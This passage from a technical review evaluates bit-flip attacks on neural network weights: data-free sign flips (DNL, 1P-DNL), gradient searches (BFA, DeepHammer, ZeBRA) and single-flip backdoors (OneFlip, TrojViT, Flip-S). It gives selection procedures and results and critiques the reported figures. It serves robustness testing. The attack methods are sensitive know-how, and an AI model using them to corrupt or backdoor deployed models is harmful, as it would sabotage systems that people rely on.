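Repeated runs are essential wherever the method involves chance. DNL needs only one run per model, but 1P-DNL depends on its random input. Galil and colleagues tried ten random seeds on five architectures and found a standard deviation in AR of 0.02, which they call negligible. They don't say whether this means 2 percentage points or 0.02 percentage points. Either is small, but EfficientNet-B4 was not among the five, and its swing between seven and eight flips is a good reason to repeat the test on that model.

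Random controls need many runs to show the spread of outcomes. Baradaran and colleagues plotted the whole distribution of accuracy for DeiT-tiny, a small vision transformer, and found considerable variation between runs at an error rate of 2 in 10 million. Testers should also say when a figure comes from the most damaging of several attempts. The most damaging of five trials is a fair estimate for an attacker who can try five times and observe the results, but it exaggerates the damage from a single attempt.

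### Changes in the features

Accuracy depends on the head and the test labels as well as the encoder. A tester can also measure how much the corruption changes the encoder's output, which requires neither a head nor labels.

The calculation is easiest to follow for a single convolution kernel. If y is its response to a patch of pixels x, flipping the sign of weight w_i changes y by −2w_i x_i. A second flip at w_j in the same kernel adds −2w_j x_j. For pixel values that average zero, Galil and colleagues give the mean squared change as

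E[(Δy)²] = 4(w_i² Σ_ii + w_j² Σ_jj + 2 w_i w_j Σ_ij)

where Σ_ii is the variance of pixel i and Σ_ij is the covariance of the two pixels. Take the horizontal-edge kernel again, with its 2 in the top row and −2 in the bottom row, and suppose that each pixel has a variance of 1. Flipping only the 2 gives a mean squared change of 4 × 4 = 16. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so suppose the ones under the 2 and the −2 have a covariance of 0.9. Flipping both weights then gives 4 × (4 + 4 − 7.2) = 3.2, a fifth of the disturbance from one flip. This is the cancellation that makes a simple count of flips a poor measure of damage.

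The equivalent for a whole encoder is to run the same images through the clean and corrupted copies and measure the distance between each image's two feature vectors, divided by the length of the clean one. This shows damage before anyone has trained a head, but it does not predict accuracy reliably. A linear head chooses between two classes by comparing two weighted sums of the features. A large change in the features doesn't affect the choice if it raises both sums equally, and a small change can reverse it if the sums were nearly tied, as they can be for two car models. Even when the average distance is low, the accuracy of a fine-grained classifier therefore still has to be measured.

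### Corruption that accuracy misses

Everything so far assumes that the attacker wants the model to fail on ordinary images. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern called a trigger to an image, and the corrupted model assigns that image to a class the attacker chose. The model still labels images without the trigger as usual. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

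In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), Li, Meng and colleagues describe OneFlip, an attack on 32-bit models that flips a single bit. In their example, flipping one exponent bit changes a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. On an ordinary image, the feature multiplied by that weight might be 0.1, so its contribution to the class score rises from 0.075 to 0.15, which rarely affects the result. The trigger raises the feature to 10, which then contributes 15, enough for the class to outscore the others.

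On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the attack had a success rate of 99.33% but reduced clean accuracy by an average of only 0.003 percentage points. That is one or two images in a validation set of 50,000, and no accuracy test would distinguish a loss that small from ordinary rounding differences between machines.

TrojViT (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) attacks transformers with 8-bit weights and needs many more flips. On DeiT-small, a 22-million-weight encoder, 880 flips gave an ASR of 99.96%. With 345 flips, the ASR was still 99.64%, and clean accuracy was 79.12% instead of 79.19%.

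| Attack and ImageNet model | Flips | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | AR | ASR, trigger only | ASR, trigger and flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojViT, DeiT-small | 880 | 79.47% | 79.19% | 0.35% | 31.23% | 99.96% |
| TrojViT, ViT-base | 1,250 | 84.07% | 83.53% | 0.64% | 6.67% | 98.82% |
| OneFlip, ViT-B/16 | 1 | 81.07% | 81.07% | 0.004% | 0.65% | 99.33% |

ASR needs the "trigger only" column as a control, just as AR needs random flips. On DeiT-small, TrojViT's trigger sends 31.23% of images to the attacker's class with no weights changed, so it acts partly as an ordinary adversarial example there. The flips account for the other 69 points. Li and colleagues also tested the flip without the trigger, and 0.11% of ImageNet images fell into the chosen class, about the one in 1,000 expected from images that belong there anyway. The same control gave 10.24% on a ten-class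 dataset, so an ASR of 10% there would not show that the attack worked.

OneFlip's attack success rate also depends on selection. Li and colleagues screened candidate weights for their effect on clean accuracy, then kept the weight and trigger pairs that reached 100% success on a sample of images. This selection is appropriate for measuring a prepared attack, but the resulting rate does not predict the effect of a random flip. Suitable weights were not rare, though. Li and colleagues found 57,574 among the 768,000 weights in the final layer of ViT-B/16, with at least 30 for every class.

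Counting flips is less straightforward in quantised models, where one flip can change many weights. In *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) attack the scale factors, which are the step sizes used in quantisation. If a flip doubled a step from 0.005 to 0.01, a stored value of 90 would represent 0.90 instead of 0.45, and every other weight sharing the step would double too. Their attack, Flip-S, reached an attack success rate above 90% with 50 flips on five transformer architectures, while earlier attacks typically stayed below 80%. They kept the flips at least 4 KB apart in memory because Rowhammer can't reliably produce them closer together.

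In a quantised encoder, flipping one bit in a scale factor changes many weights, so a report should give both the number of flips and the number of weights affected. A test that flips bits only in the stored integers can make the encoder look safer than it is because it leaves out the scale factors. Quantisation also does not rule out a backdoor with a single flip, since *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents one for quantised models.

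Attack success rate (ASR) measures how well a known attack works, and a defender without the trigger cannot compute it. Measuring features on ordinary images doesn't detect OneFlip, because the attack changes a weight in the final classification layer and leaves the encoder's output unchanged. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would reveal the flip.

OneFlip is also limited as evidence about pretrained encoders because the flipped weight is in the final layer, the head, which a developer discards when fitting a new one. TrojViT starts from weights in the last attention layer as well as the classification layer, so some of its changes could stay with the encoder. A tester has to measure on the new task whether a trigger still works after fine-tuning.

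## Finding sensitive bits by gradient search

The most thorough way to find a network's sensitive bits is to flip every bit in turn, measure the accuracy, and flip it back. Researchers have done this for tiny networks and for samples of the bits in larger ones. For whole encoders, they use gradients to estimate in a single backward pass how much each possible flip would raise the model's error.

### Testing bits one at a time

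In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) report in full the survey of 19 convolutional networks that Hong later summarised. The networks had 32-bit weights and covered six architectures and three tasks (MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet). In the eight digit networks, the largest with about 86,000 weights, they flipped every bit of every weight and measured accuracy on the whole validation set. They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits lowered accuracy by more than 10% of its clean value.

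They estimated that the same test on VGG16, with 138 million weights, would take 942 days, so for ImageNet they flipped only the top exponent bit, measured accuracy on a tenth of the validation images, and sampled 20,000 weights per network, repeating the sampling five times.

About half the weights were vulnerable in nearly every network. On ImageNet, the share was 47.8% for ResNet-50 and ranged from 40.8% to 49.0% across the five models. InceptionV3 had the lowest share, but its file includes extra classifiers that are not used after training. Excluding those weights raised its share to 46.5%.

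Flipping the top exponent bit does the most damage because it multiplies a weight below 2 in magnitude by 2^128, whereas flipping any other bit leaves the magnitude below 2. In the five networks for which Hong and colleagues counted flips by direction, every damaging flip changed a 0 to a 1.

The share is near half because of ReLU, a common function between layers that replaces negative values with 0. A huge positive weight usually produces a huge positive value, which overwhelms the other values in later layers. If the weight is negative, the value is usually negative too, and ReLU turns it into 0, so the network loses little more than one feature. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in a digit-recognition network with a function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from 50.2% to 99.2%.

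They also argued that sign flips cannot do severe damage because they change a typical weight by at most 2. Galil and colleagues ruined ResNet-50 with two sign flips, so this does not hold as a general rule. The survey tested no sign bits on ImageNet, so it could not have found such cases there.

An attacker who can flip the top exponent bits of floating-point weights hardly needs a search, because half the weights are vulnerable. Hong and colleagues found that quantising a digit-recognition network to integers cut the vulnerable share from 50% to between 1% and 2%. The early search methods therefore concentrated on 8-bit weights, although *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) later presented one for floating point.

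### How BFA chooses a flip

BFA, also called progressive bit search, comes from Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*. It needs the exact weights and a small batch of images, 256 in the ImageNet tests. It needs no labels, because it treats the clean model's own outputs as the right answers. Each round selects one flip:

1. Run the batch forward to get the loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the clean ones, and backward to get the gradient of the loss for every bit.
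2. In each layer, pick the bit with the largest gradient whose flip should raise the loss.
3. Flip that bit, run the batch again, record the loss, and restore the bit.
4. After trying every layer, make the flip that gave the highest loss permanent.
5. Start again with the damaged network, until accuracy reaches the target or the flips run out.

The gradient for a bit follows from the gradient for its weight. If Δ is the layer's step size and v_i is what bit i counts for in two's complement, then

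∂L/∂b_i = (∂L/∂w) × Δ × v_i

If a bit's gradient is positive, changing the bit from 0 to 1 should raise the loss; if it is negative, changing the bit from 1 to 0 should. Within each weight, the top bit's gradient is the largest in magnitude, so BFA favours top bits whenever flipping them is expected to raise the loss.

A network with two layers and three weights is small enough to work through by hand. Each weight is a 4-bit integer whose bits are worth −8, 4, 2 and 1, and the step size is 1. Layer 1 has the weights a = 3 (0011) and b = 1 (0001), and layer 2 has c = 2 (0010). The batch is one image with pixel values 2 and 1. Layer 1 computes 2a + b = 7, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. Layer 2 multiplies this by c to get a score of 14. A positive score counts as correct, and the loss is the negative of the score, −14.

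The gradients for a, b and c are −4, −2 and −7. Multiplying by −8 gives 32, 16 and 56 for their top bits. These bits are all 0, so they can flip to 1. The candidate from layer 1 is the top bit of a, and the one from layer 2 is the top bit of c.

| Round | Candidate flip | Predicted rise in loss | Weight | Score after flip | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, top bit | 32 | 3 → −5 | 0 | 14 |
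| 1 | c, top bit (kept) | 56 | 2 → −6 | −42 | 56 |
| 2 | a, bit worth 4 (kept) | 48 | 3 → 7 | −90 | 48 |
| 2 | c, bit worth 2 | 14 | −6 → −8 | −56 | 14 |

The first row shows why BFA tries each candidate instead of relying on the gradient's prediction. When a is −5, layer 1 computes −9, ReLU turns that into 0, and the loss rises by less than half the predicted amount.

In the second round c is negative, so the gradient for a changes to 12. The top bit of a now has the largest gradient in layer 1 by magnitude, at −96, but it is already 0, and flipping it would repair some of the damage. BFA needs the direction check to rule out such flips. Rakin and colleagues describe ranking the bits before checking direction, so the bit selected from a layer can be one that should not be flipped. Anyone reimplementing BFA should state which order they used, because it can change the flip count.

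BFA can also undo its own flips. In one of the 60 CIFAR-10 runs that Rakin and colleagues report, it made 23 flips but left only 21 bits changed.

### Adding memory limits: DeepHammer

BFA assumes that every bit can flip, but DeepHammer, by Yao and colleagues, searches only among flips that a particular memory module permits. It tests the p bits with the largest gradients in each layer and ranks them by how much accuracy each one removes. It then accepts the highest-ranked bit that can be matched to a weak memory cell that flips in the required direction.

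The accepted flip can be much less effective than the best one, but when the memory has many weak cells, the attack needs few extra flips. Yao and colleagues needed 21 flips for an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 20 when they ignored which memory cells could be flipped. Rakin and colleagues needed only 7 to 17 for a network of the same design and format. Differences between trained copies, image batches and search settings apparently affected the number of flips more than the memory constraint did.

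The batch also affects how the network fails. Yao and colleagues noticed that the corrupted network assigned almost every image to one class, and that this class depended on the images used in the search. When they searched with images from a single class, 18 flips made the network assign 99.63% of the test images to that class. A tester should therefore draw the batch from all classes, unless they want to measure how the network fails when the search targets one class.

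### Replacing the images: ZeBRA

An attacker without suitable images can make some. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *ZeBRA*, take advantage of batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales features and stores their mean and standard deviation from training. ZeBRA starts with random pixels and a random class label. It then adjusts the pixels by gradient descent until the network assigns them to that class and their features have roughly the stored statistics. The quantity it minimises is

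0.2 × (classification loss) + 0.1 × Σ (‖μ′_i − μ_i‖² + ‖σ′_i − σ_i‖²)

where μ_i and σ_i are the stored mean and standard deviation in layer i, μ′_i and σ′_i are those of the synthetic images, and the sum runs over the batch-normalisation layers. The search itself is the same as in BFA, on 64 synthetic images. If it misses its target within the allowed number of flips, ZeBRA makes a new batch and tries again.

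The fitting is essential. With unfitted random images, Park and colleagues did not reach their target on ResNet-20 within 40 flips.

Their main results are not fully data-free, because they used real validation images to decide when accuracy had fallen far enough. When they used synthetic images for this too, estimated accuracy fell faster than real accuracy and some runs stopped early. ResNet-50 then kept 12.3% accuracy on average, instead of falling to about 0.15%.

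ZeBRA also depends on stored statistics that many newer encoders lack. Standard vision transformers use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation for each input, so the model file contains no statistics for the synthetic images to match.

### What a search costs

The compute needed depends mainly on how many times the attacker runs the batch through the model. In the table, L is the number of layers.

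| Search | Forward passes per flip | Backward passes per flip | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFA | L + 1 | 1 | None |
| DeepHammer | p × L + 1 | 1 | Accuracy test for each candidate |
| ZeBRA | L + 1 | 1 | One forward and one backward pass per step of image fitting |

ResNet-50 has 54 layers with weights that BFA can attack. Eleven flips therefore take 605 forward and 11 backward passes, and with 256 images in the batch, the forward passes process about 155,000 images. Checking accuracy on all 50,000 validation images after every flip would process another 550,000, so the checks would take more computation than the search. The single-bit survey needed far more computation because it tested 100,000 flips on 5,000 images each, or 500 million images per ImageNet network.

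Park and colleagues report that the BFA search on ResNet-50 averaged 21 seconds on one consumer graphics card. ZeBRA took 13 seconds to make its images and 11 to search. Galil and colleagues object that searches with many passes are impractical in real time, which matters only if the attacker has to run the search on the victim's system.

### Early results on ImageNet

All the results below are for 8-bit integer weights, and in all of them ImageNet accuracy ended at about 0.2% or less.

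| Network | Search | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | BFA, Rakin and colleagues | 11 (median of 5 runs) |
| ResNet-50 | BFA, rerun by Park and colleagues | 2 to 30, mean 8.42 (50 runs) |
| ResNet-50 | ZeBRA | 4 to 6, mean 4.70 (50 runs) |
| ResNet-50 | DeepHammer | 23 (fewest found) |
| MobileNet-V2 | BFA, rerun by Park and colleagues | 1 to 8, mean 2.65 (50 runs) |
| MobileNet-V2 | ZeBRA | 1 to 2, mean 1.68 (50 runs) |
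| MobileNet-V2 | DeepHammer | 2 (fewest found) |

Later comparisons list BFA at 5 flips on ResNet-50 in some places and 11 in others. Rakin and colleagues report 11. The figure of 5 falls within the range of the rerun, so it could come from a lucky run, but it isn't comparable to another method's median or mean.

Some figures in the original papers also need checking. Rakin and colleagues give the share of changed bits in ResNet-50 first as 0.00003% and later as 0.000003%, but 11 bits out of 204 million is about 0.000005%. Park and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.014 for ZeBRA on MobileNet-V2, but bit-flip counts of 1 and 2 with a mean of 1.68 have a standard deviation of about 0.47.

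Park and colleagues conclude that ZeBRA needs 1.6 times fewer flips than BFA on ImageNet. Part of that advantage may come from the fact that ZeBRA can discard a bad batch, whereas each BFA run had to keep the batch it started with.

MobileNet-V2 was the weakest network in both studies that included it. Park and colleagues attribute this to its paired layers, where one layer filters each channel separately and the next mixes all the channels. If a bit flip makes one channel's values very large, the mixing layer spreads them to every output.

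The papers on these three searches tested only convolutional networks, so they report no results for ViT-B/16. BFA could run on a transformer because it needs only gradients. OneFlip's single-flip result for ViT-B/16 can't replace the missing results, because the attack planted a backdoor in 32-bit weights and left ordinary accuracy intact.

### Why a failed search proves little

If a search ruins a model by flipping k bits, the smallest number of flips that can ruin it is at most k. The search gives no lower bound, so the true minimum may be much smaller.

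BFA is greedy, meaning it takes the best single flip at each step and does not plan ahead. Suppose a model's score is the larger of two features plus a third feature, where the first two are each worth 5 and the third is worth 2. The answer is right while the score is above 4, and one flip can set any one feature to 0. Removing one of the first two features doesn't change the score, because the other is still worth 5. A greedy search therefore removes the third feature first, which lowers the score from 7 to 5. It then still has to remove both of the others, so it needs three flips when removing the first two features would have been enough. If the search stops when no single flip raises the loss, it stops after removing the third feature and reports failure, even though two flips could have made the answer wrong.

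*Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) describes BFA as moving on to two or more flips at once when no single flip helps. The search cannot try every combination, because an 8-bit ResNet-50 has about 2 × 10^16 pairs of bits, and testing them at a thousand a second would take more than 600,000 years.

When BFA was rerun on the same network, one batch led to 30 flips and another to 2, so a single run can give a loose upper bound on the minimum number of flips. Park and colleagues say that ZeBRA is guaranteed to find the minimum, but in their own table its best run on ResNet-50 took 4 flips, while BFA's best took 2.

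A search can also fail if it is restricted to the wrong layer. When Rakin and colleagues ran BFA against VGG16 on CIFAR-10, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10.06%, which is no better than guessing, but 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.61%.

Some attacks reported as failures still left the network with little better accuracy than guessing. Park and colleagues found that 26% of BFA runs on CIFAR-10 missed their target within 50 flips. The target was 10% accuracy, the rate for guessing, whereas Rakin and colleagues had stopped at 11%. For 8-bit ResNet-20, the average accuracy after the attack was 10.05%. Successful runs ended at 10% or below, so the average must include the failed runs, which probably ended only just above 10%.

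A model can remain vulnerable after the bits found by one search are protected. Yao and colleagues ran their search on VGG-16, blocked the bits it selected from being flipped, and repeated this for ten rounds without making the attack much weaker. Any report that an encoder "survived BFA at k = 10" should therefore include the number of batches, the layers and bits the search could use, and the stopping rule. Even with these details, the result applies only to those runs and doesn't guarantee that the encoder would survive other bit flips.

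Proving a lower bound on the number of flips an attack needs requires either an exhaustive test, such as the single-flip test on the digit networks, or a mathematical argument. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024) offer such an argument in *DeepNcode*, based on how the weights are stored. They replace two's complement with longer codes chosen so that changing one valid weight into another takes several flips. In their 4-bit example, turning 5 into −3 takes one flip in two's complement and seven in the code. They conclude that an attack will always need several times more flips than on the unprotected model, even if someone invents a better search. But this guarantee is a multiple of the unprotected model's true minimum, which no search has established.

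## Finding sensitive weights without data

Deep Neural Lesion (DNL) needs neither the images nor the many model runs that a gradient search such as BFA requires. It picks the largest stored weights in the early layers and flips their signs. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv first described it in *No Data, No Optimization* in February 2025, and the journal version followed in March 2026. They justify the method partly with a formula from the pruning literature and partly with experiments, which are the stronger support.

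### Ranking weights by size

DNL has four steps:

1. Take all the weights in the first ten layers.
2. Sort them by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Go down the list and pick k weights, with at most one from any convolution kernel.
4. Flip the sign bit of each.

In ResNet-50, the first ten convolutions hold about 206,000 of the 25.6 million weights, so DNL sorts less than 1% of the model.

Anyone reimplementing DNL has to settle some details that the published algorithm leaves open, including what counts as a layer. The first ten layers of a ViT-B end early in the third block if each weight matrix is a layer, with query, key and value combined in one matrix, but they cover ten of the twelve blocks if each block is a layer.

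"Kernel" is ambiguous too. A convolutional layer has a grid of weights for each pair of input and output channels, and the word can mean one grid or all the grids that feed one output channel. In a layer with 1×1 grids, a kernel in the narrower sense has only one weight, so the one-per-kernel limit has no effect. Normalisation layers also store a scale for each channel, often close to 1, and these scales could fill the top of the list if they count as weights.

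### What the second-order expansion predicts

The formula comes from Optimal Brain Damage, an early pruning method that estimates how much a network's loss rises when someone deletes a weight. For a small change Δw in the weights, the loss R changes by roughly

ΔR ≈ gᵀΔw + ½ ΔwᵀHΔw

Here g is the gradient, or slope, of the loss, and H is the Hessian, a table of its second derivatives. The diagonal entry H_ii is the curvature for weight i, and the other entries measure how changing one weight alters the slope for another.

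Galil and colleagues simplify this in three steps. They assume that training has reached a minimum, where the slope is about zero, so the first term disappears. They treat the Hessian as diagonal, which removes all interactions between weights. A sign flip changes w by −2w, so what remains is

ΔR_i ≈ ½ (−2w_i)² H_ii = 2 w_i² H_ii

For a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 3, the predicted rise is 1.5. Deleting the weight would give a predicted rise of ½w²H, or 0.375. The last step assumes that curvature is about the same for all weights in a layer, so the largest weights give the largest predicted damage and nobody has to compute H.

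The assumption that the weights are at a minimum of the loss suits the task the encoder was trained on. It fits less well when someone freezes the encoder and adds a head for a new task, because the encoder's weights were never trained to reduce the new task's loss. The slope is then not zero, and the missing term, −2wg, can be larger than the curvature term and can have either sign.

DNL sorts the weights of ten layers in one list, so it needs similar curvature across those layers as well as within each one. In a network with ReLU, doubling all the weights that feed into a feature and halving those applied to its output leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The doubled weights move up DNL's list, although flipping them does the same damage as before. The full formula accounts for this, because the curvature H falls to a quarter when w doubles, so w²H stays the same. An encoder with sensitive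 weights can therefore still show a low loss under DNL if those weights happen to be small.

The expansion is also reliable only for small changes, and a sign flip changes a weight by twice its magnitude. Hong objects to applying the pruning results to bit flips for a similar reason. Optimal Brain Damage treats an error as a small numerical disturbance, while one flipped bit can change a value greatly. Two invented loss functions show how wrong the prediction can be. Both have a minimum at w = 1, and the flip changes w to −1.

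| Loss function | Curvature at w = 1 | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w² − 1)² | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| (w − 1)⁴ | 0 | 0 | 16 |

For the upper function, −1 and 1 are equally good values. The lower function is so flat around its minimum that the curvature there does not indicate the steep rise further out.

Galil and colleagues add that choosing the largest weights maximises a "certified lower bound" on the damage. If the curvature is at least μ in every direction, the loss rises by at least 2μ times the sum of the squares of the chosen weights. This is guaranteed only if the curvature stays at or above μ all the way from w to −w. A ReLU network has no positive μ even at w, because the loss does not change under the rescaling described above. Since μ can be at most 0, the bound does not guarantee any damage.

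### One flip per kernel

The derivation treats the Hessian as diagonal and so ignores interactions between weights, but DNL allows only one flip per kernel because of these interactions. The formula for the mean squared change in a kernel's response contains an interaction term, 2 w_i w_j Σ_ij, which determines whether a second flip adds to the damage or undoes some of it. Neighbouring pixels usually have a positive covariance Σ_ij, so two flips on opposite sides of an edge detector partly cancel, as they did in the horizontal-edge kernel.

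If both weights have the same sign, the second flip does more damage in the same kernel than in a different one. For example, flipping the 2 in that kernel's top row and the 1 beside it gives a mean squared change of 4 × (4 + 1 + 3.6) = 34.4, again with a variance of 1 per pixel and a covariance of 0.9. If the same two weights were in separate kernels, the change would be 16 + 4 = 20. DNL's limit avoids cancellation but also rules out pairs like this one. A rule that compared the signs first might do better, but Galil and colleagues do not report trying one.

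Their clearest example of cancellation is MobileNetV3-Large, a small convolutional network that starts at 74.0% accuracy on ImageNet.

| Flips | AR | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The two largest weights | 81.3% | 13.8% |
| A third in the same kernel as the second | 47.0% | 39.3% |
| A third in a different kernel | 94.0% | 4.4% |

Placing the third flip in the same kernel nearly triples the remaining accuracy, while placing it in a different kernel leaves the network almost useless.

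RegNetY-16GF, a larger network, is a weaker example. After six flips it has lost 74.2% of its accuracy, and a seventh flip in a kernel that already has one reduces the loss to 66.5%. With the limit of one flip per kernel, the loss after seven flips is 73.2%, still slightly lower than after six. Flips in different kernels can evidently also cancel, since later layers combine the kernels' outputs, so the limit does not guarantee that damage grows with every flip.

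### Choosing the layers

The best evidence for concentrating on early layers comes from ShuffleNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. Galil and colleagues ran DNL on this network several times, changing only the range of layers that DNL could target. The table gives AR in per cent.

| Layers available | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
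| Layers 1 to 100 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Layers 1 to 10 | 93.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Layers 1 and 2 | 93.9 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Layer 1 only | 59.5 | 53.7 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
| The final ten | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

ShuffleNetV2's largest weights are in its later layers, and flipping them has almost no effect. Flipping a single smaller weight in the second layer removes 93.9% of the accuracy. This is direct evidence against using size to compare weights from distant layers, and it is consistent with the objection that curvature varies from layer to layer. In most of the networks that Galil and colleagues tested, the largest weights were already in the early layers, so ranking weights across all layers would often have picked similar weights.

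An error made early passes through every later layer and can grow in each one. If each of 20 later layers can enlarge the error by a factor of up to 1.5, it can grow by a factor of up to 1.5^20, or about 3,300. This is an upper bound. The real growth may be far smaller, and the error may even shrink. Galil and colleagues say they use this argument as motivation, not as proof that early layers are the best target.

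The range of layers in which DNL does the most damage varies among language models. In Qwen3-4B, 30 DNL flips in the first five blocks removed only 2.3% of the accuracy on mathematics problems, while 14 flips chosen from all layers removed all of it. Two other language models failed with fewer flips when DNL was restricted to the first five blocks. Someone testing a vision transformer should therefore try several ranges of layers and report each result.

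For the vision models, the paper describes no control that flips random signs only in the first ten layers. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the damage depends on picking the largest weights and how much on picking early ones. The control would take little compute, and for an encoder like ShuffleNetV2 it could change how a tester explains the result.

### Adding one pass on a random input

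The stronger variant, 1P-DNL, keeps the layer and kernel limits but replaces size with a score that also uses gradients. The attacker feeds the network one image of random noise, adds up all the class scores to get a single number R, and runs one backward pass. This gives g, the rate at which R changes with each weight. The score is

S(w) = |w| + |wg + ½ w²H|, with g² in place of H

The |w| term is the one DNL uses to rank weights. The product wg is large when a weight is large and the output is sensitive to it. The last term is meant to add curvature, and it uses g² to avoid computing second derivatives. The calculation for two invented weights follows.

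| Quantity | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| g | 0.1 | 3 |
| w × g | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| ½ × w² × g² | 0.004 | 0.72 |
| Score | 0.994 | 2.32 |

DNL would flip A because it is larger. 1P-DNL would flip B, which has far more influence on the output.

On ResNet-50, corrupting the single weight that 1P-DNL ranks highest removes 99.4% of the accuracy, compared with 6.7% for DNL's first choice. The extra pass does not always help, though. EfficientNetV2-S has an mAR(10) of 49.5% under DNL but 7.5% under 1P-DNL, so a tester should run both and report the greater loss.

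The score is harder to justify than its results suggest, because the expression wg + ½w²H predicts what happens when a weight doubles, not when its sign flips. For a sign flip, the same expansion gives −2wg + 2w²H. With g² in place of H, this predicts that flipping weight B would change R by 0.48. If B's gradient were −3 instead of 3, the predicted change would be 5.28, eleven times as much, but B's score would drop from 2.32 to 0.88, below that of A. The score can therefore rank one flip above another that the expansion predicts would do more damage.

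g² is also a poor estimate of curvature here. In a ReLU network with fixed normalisation, each class score is piecewise linear in any one weight, so the true curvature is zero almost everywhere. In practice, the squared term just gives extra emphasis to weights with a large wg, by an amount that depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying every class score by ten would not change any predictions, but it would make wg ten times larger and the squared term a hundred times larger relative to |w|.

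Adding up the class scores also hides some changes. If a flip raises one class's score by 5 and lowers another's by 5, the sum stays the same even though the predicted class may change. This matters more for an encoder without a classifier, where a tester would have to sum the features instead. Many vision transformers end in layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean, so the features sum to zero before the layer applies its learned scales. If those scales are all equal, the gradient of the sum is zero and 1P-DNL becomes plain DNL. The sum of squared features has the same problem, because layer normalisation also fixes the variance. A random weighting of the features would avoid both problems.

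Galil and colleagues compared seven scoring rules on their 48 ImageNet models. Besides weight size, they tried wg alone, the curvature term alone, two forms of GraSP (a pruning rule that multiplies each weight by an estimate of its effect on the gradient), and their own score with and without the squared term. Some networks withstood flips chosen by size but failed when the curvature term chose them, and others did the opposite. Adding the two kinds of score together damaged the models most reliably. Galil and colleagues designed the combined score in response to these mixed results and tested it on the same 48 models, so its advantage may be smaller on other encoders.

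Attacks that use no data are still weaker on some networks. Rakin and colleagues used BFA, which relies on a batch of images, to cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% with 13 bit flips. Ten flips chosen by either DNL or 1P-DNL, which use no data, leave it at 20.5%. The comparison is rough because BFA attacked 8-bit weights and used three more flips.

### Sign flips against exponent flips

Galil and colleagues argue that flipping the signs of weights usually damages vision models more than flipping the top exponent bit. They tested both on eleven networks with full-precision weights.

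| Model | Sign, AR(10) | Exponent, AR(10) | Sign, mAR(10) | Exponent, mAR(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 91.8 | 53.9 | 91.6 | 34.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.6 | 99.9 | 38.6 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 56.3 | 99.9 | 76.3 | 92.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.7 | 70.9 | 52.7 | 65.5 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| MobileNet-V3 | 99.4 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 70.5 |
| Inception-V3 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 52.1 | 99.9 |
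| RegNetY-16GF | 82.9 | 78.8 | 61.9 | 48.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.8 | 37.4 | 77.7 | 22.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.8 | 82.4 | 99.5 | 47.3 |
| AlexNet | 88.5 | 99.8 | 43.5 | 36.0 |

After ten flips, sign bits do more damage than exponent bits on six models and less on four, and the two are tied on MobileNet-V2. On ResNet-50 and AlexNet, using mAR as the measure changes which type does more damage.

Some of the sign figures are also uncertain. The two for ResNet-34 look swapped, since the paper's full results give 76.3% as its loss after ten flips. For ResNet-50, the full results give a conflicting figure of 51.9%, which would put exponent flips ahead on both measures. That conflict may come from two differently trained copies of the model, since Galil and colleagues list ResNet-50's starting accuracy as 76.1% on their project page but 80.4% in the paper's tables.

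The choice of weights probably matters more than these discrepancies. Galil and colleagues do not describe a separate ranking for exponent flips on vision models, so they presumably used the one built for sign flips. That ranking is poorly suited to exponent flips because it does not account for the two properties of a weight that usually make such a flip mild: a magnitude of 2 or more, and a negative sign in a network with ReLU.

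A ranking designed for exponent flips would choose positive weights below 2, and might well reverse several rows of the table. The GPU experiments also suggest this, since one exponent flip destroyed each of five ImageNet models with 16-bit weights. The table compares how well one ranking works for two kinds of flip, so it does not settle which bit is more dangerous in an encoder.

Galil and colleagues also prefer the sign bit because it is easy to find, since it is always the top bit of a weight. The top exponent bit is always the next one, so it is just as easy to find.

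The two sets of results for the text encoders are not comparable. Ten exponent flips remove 63.97% of BERT's accuracy on MRPC, and 62.72% and 65.32% of the accuracy of two related models. All three end at 31.6%, about what a model scores by always giving the rarer answer. This is an ordinary collapse measured on the plain AR scale, so the sign-flip figures, which imply accuracies far below guessing, are less likely to use an adjusted scale. The journal version explains that the sign-flip figures average the loss over budgets from 10 to 100 flips in steps of 10, but larger budgets cannot account for scores that low.

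### How the 8-bit results were made

Galil and colleagues compare DNL with BFA, DeepHammer and ZeBRA on ImageNet models they describe as 8-bit. An appendix gives a longer version of the same comparison for "full precision models". All results that appear in both versions match to a tenth of a per cent, including DNL's 6.6% after one flip on ResNet-50 and 99.3% after five on ViT-B/16. Rounding alone changes a model's accuracy slightly, so separate runs in two number formats would be very unlikely to agree this closely. The two versions probably report the same runs under different labels.

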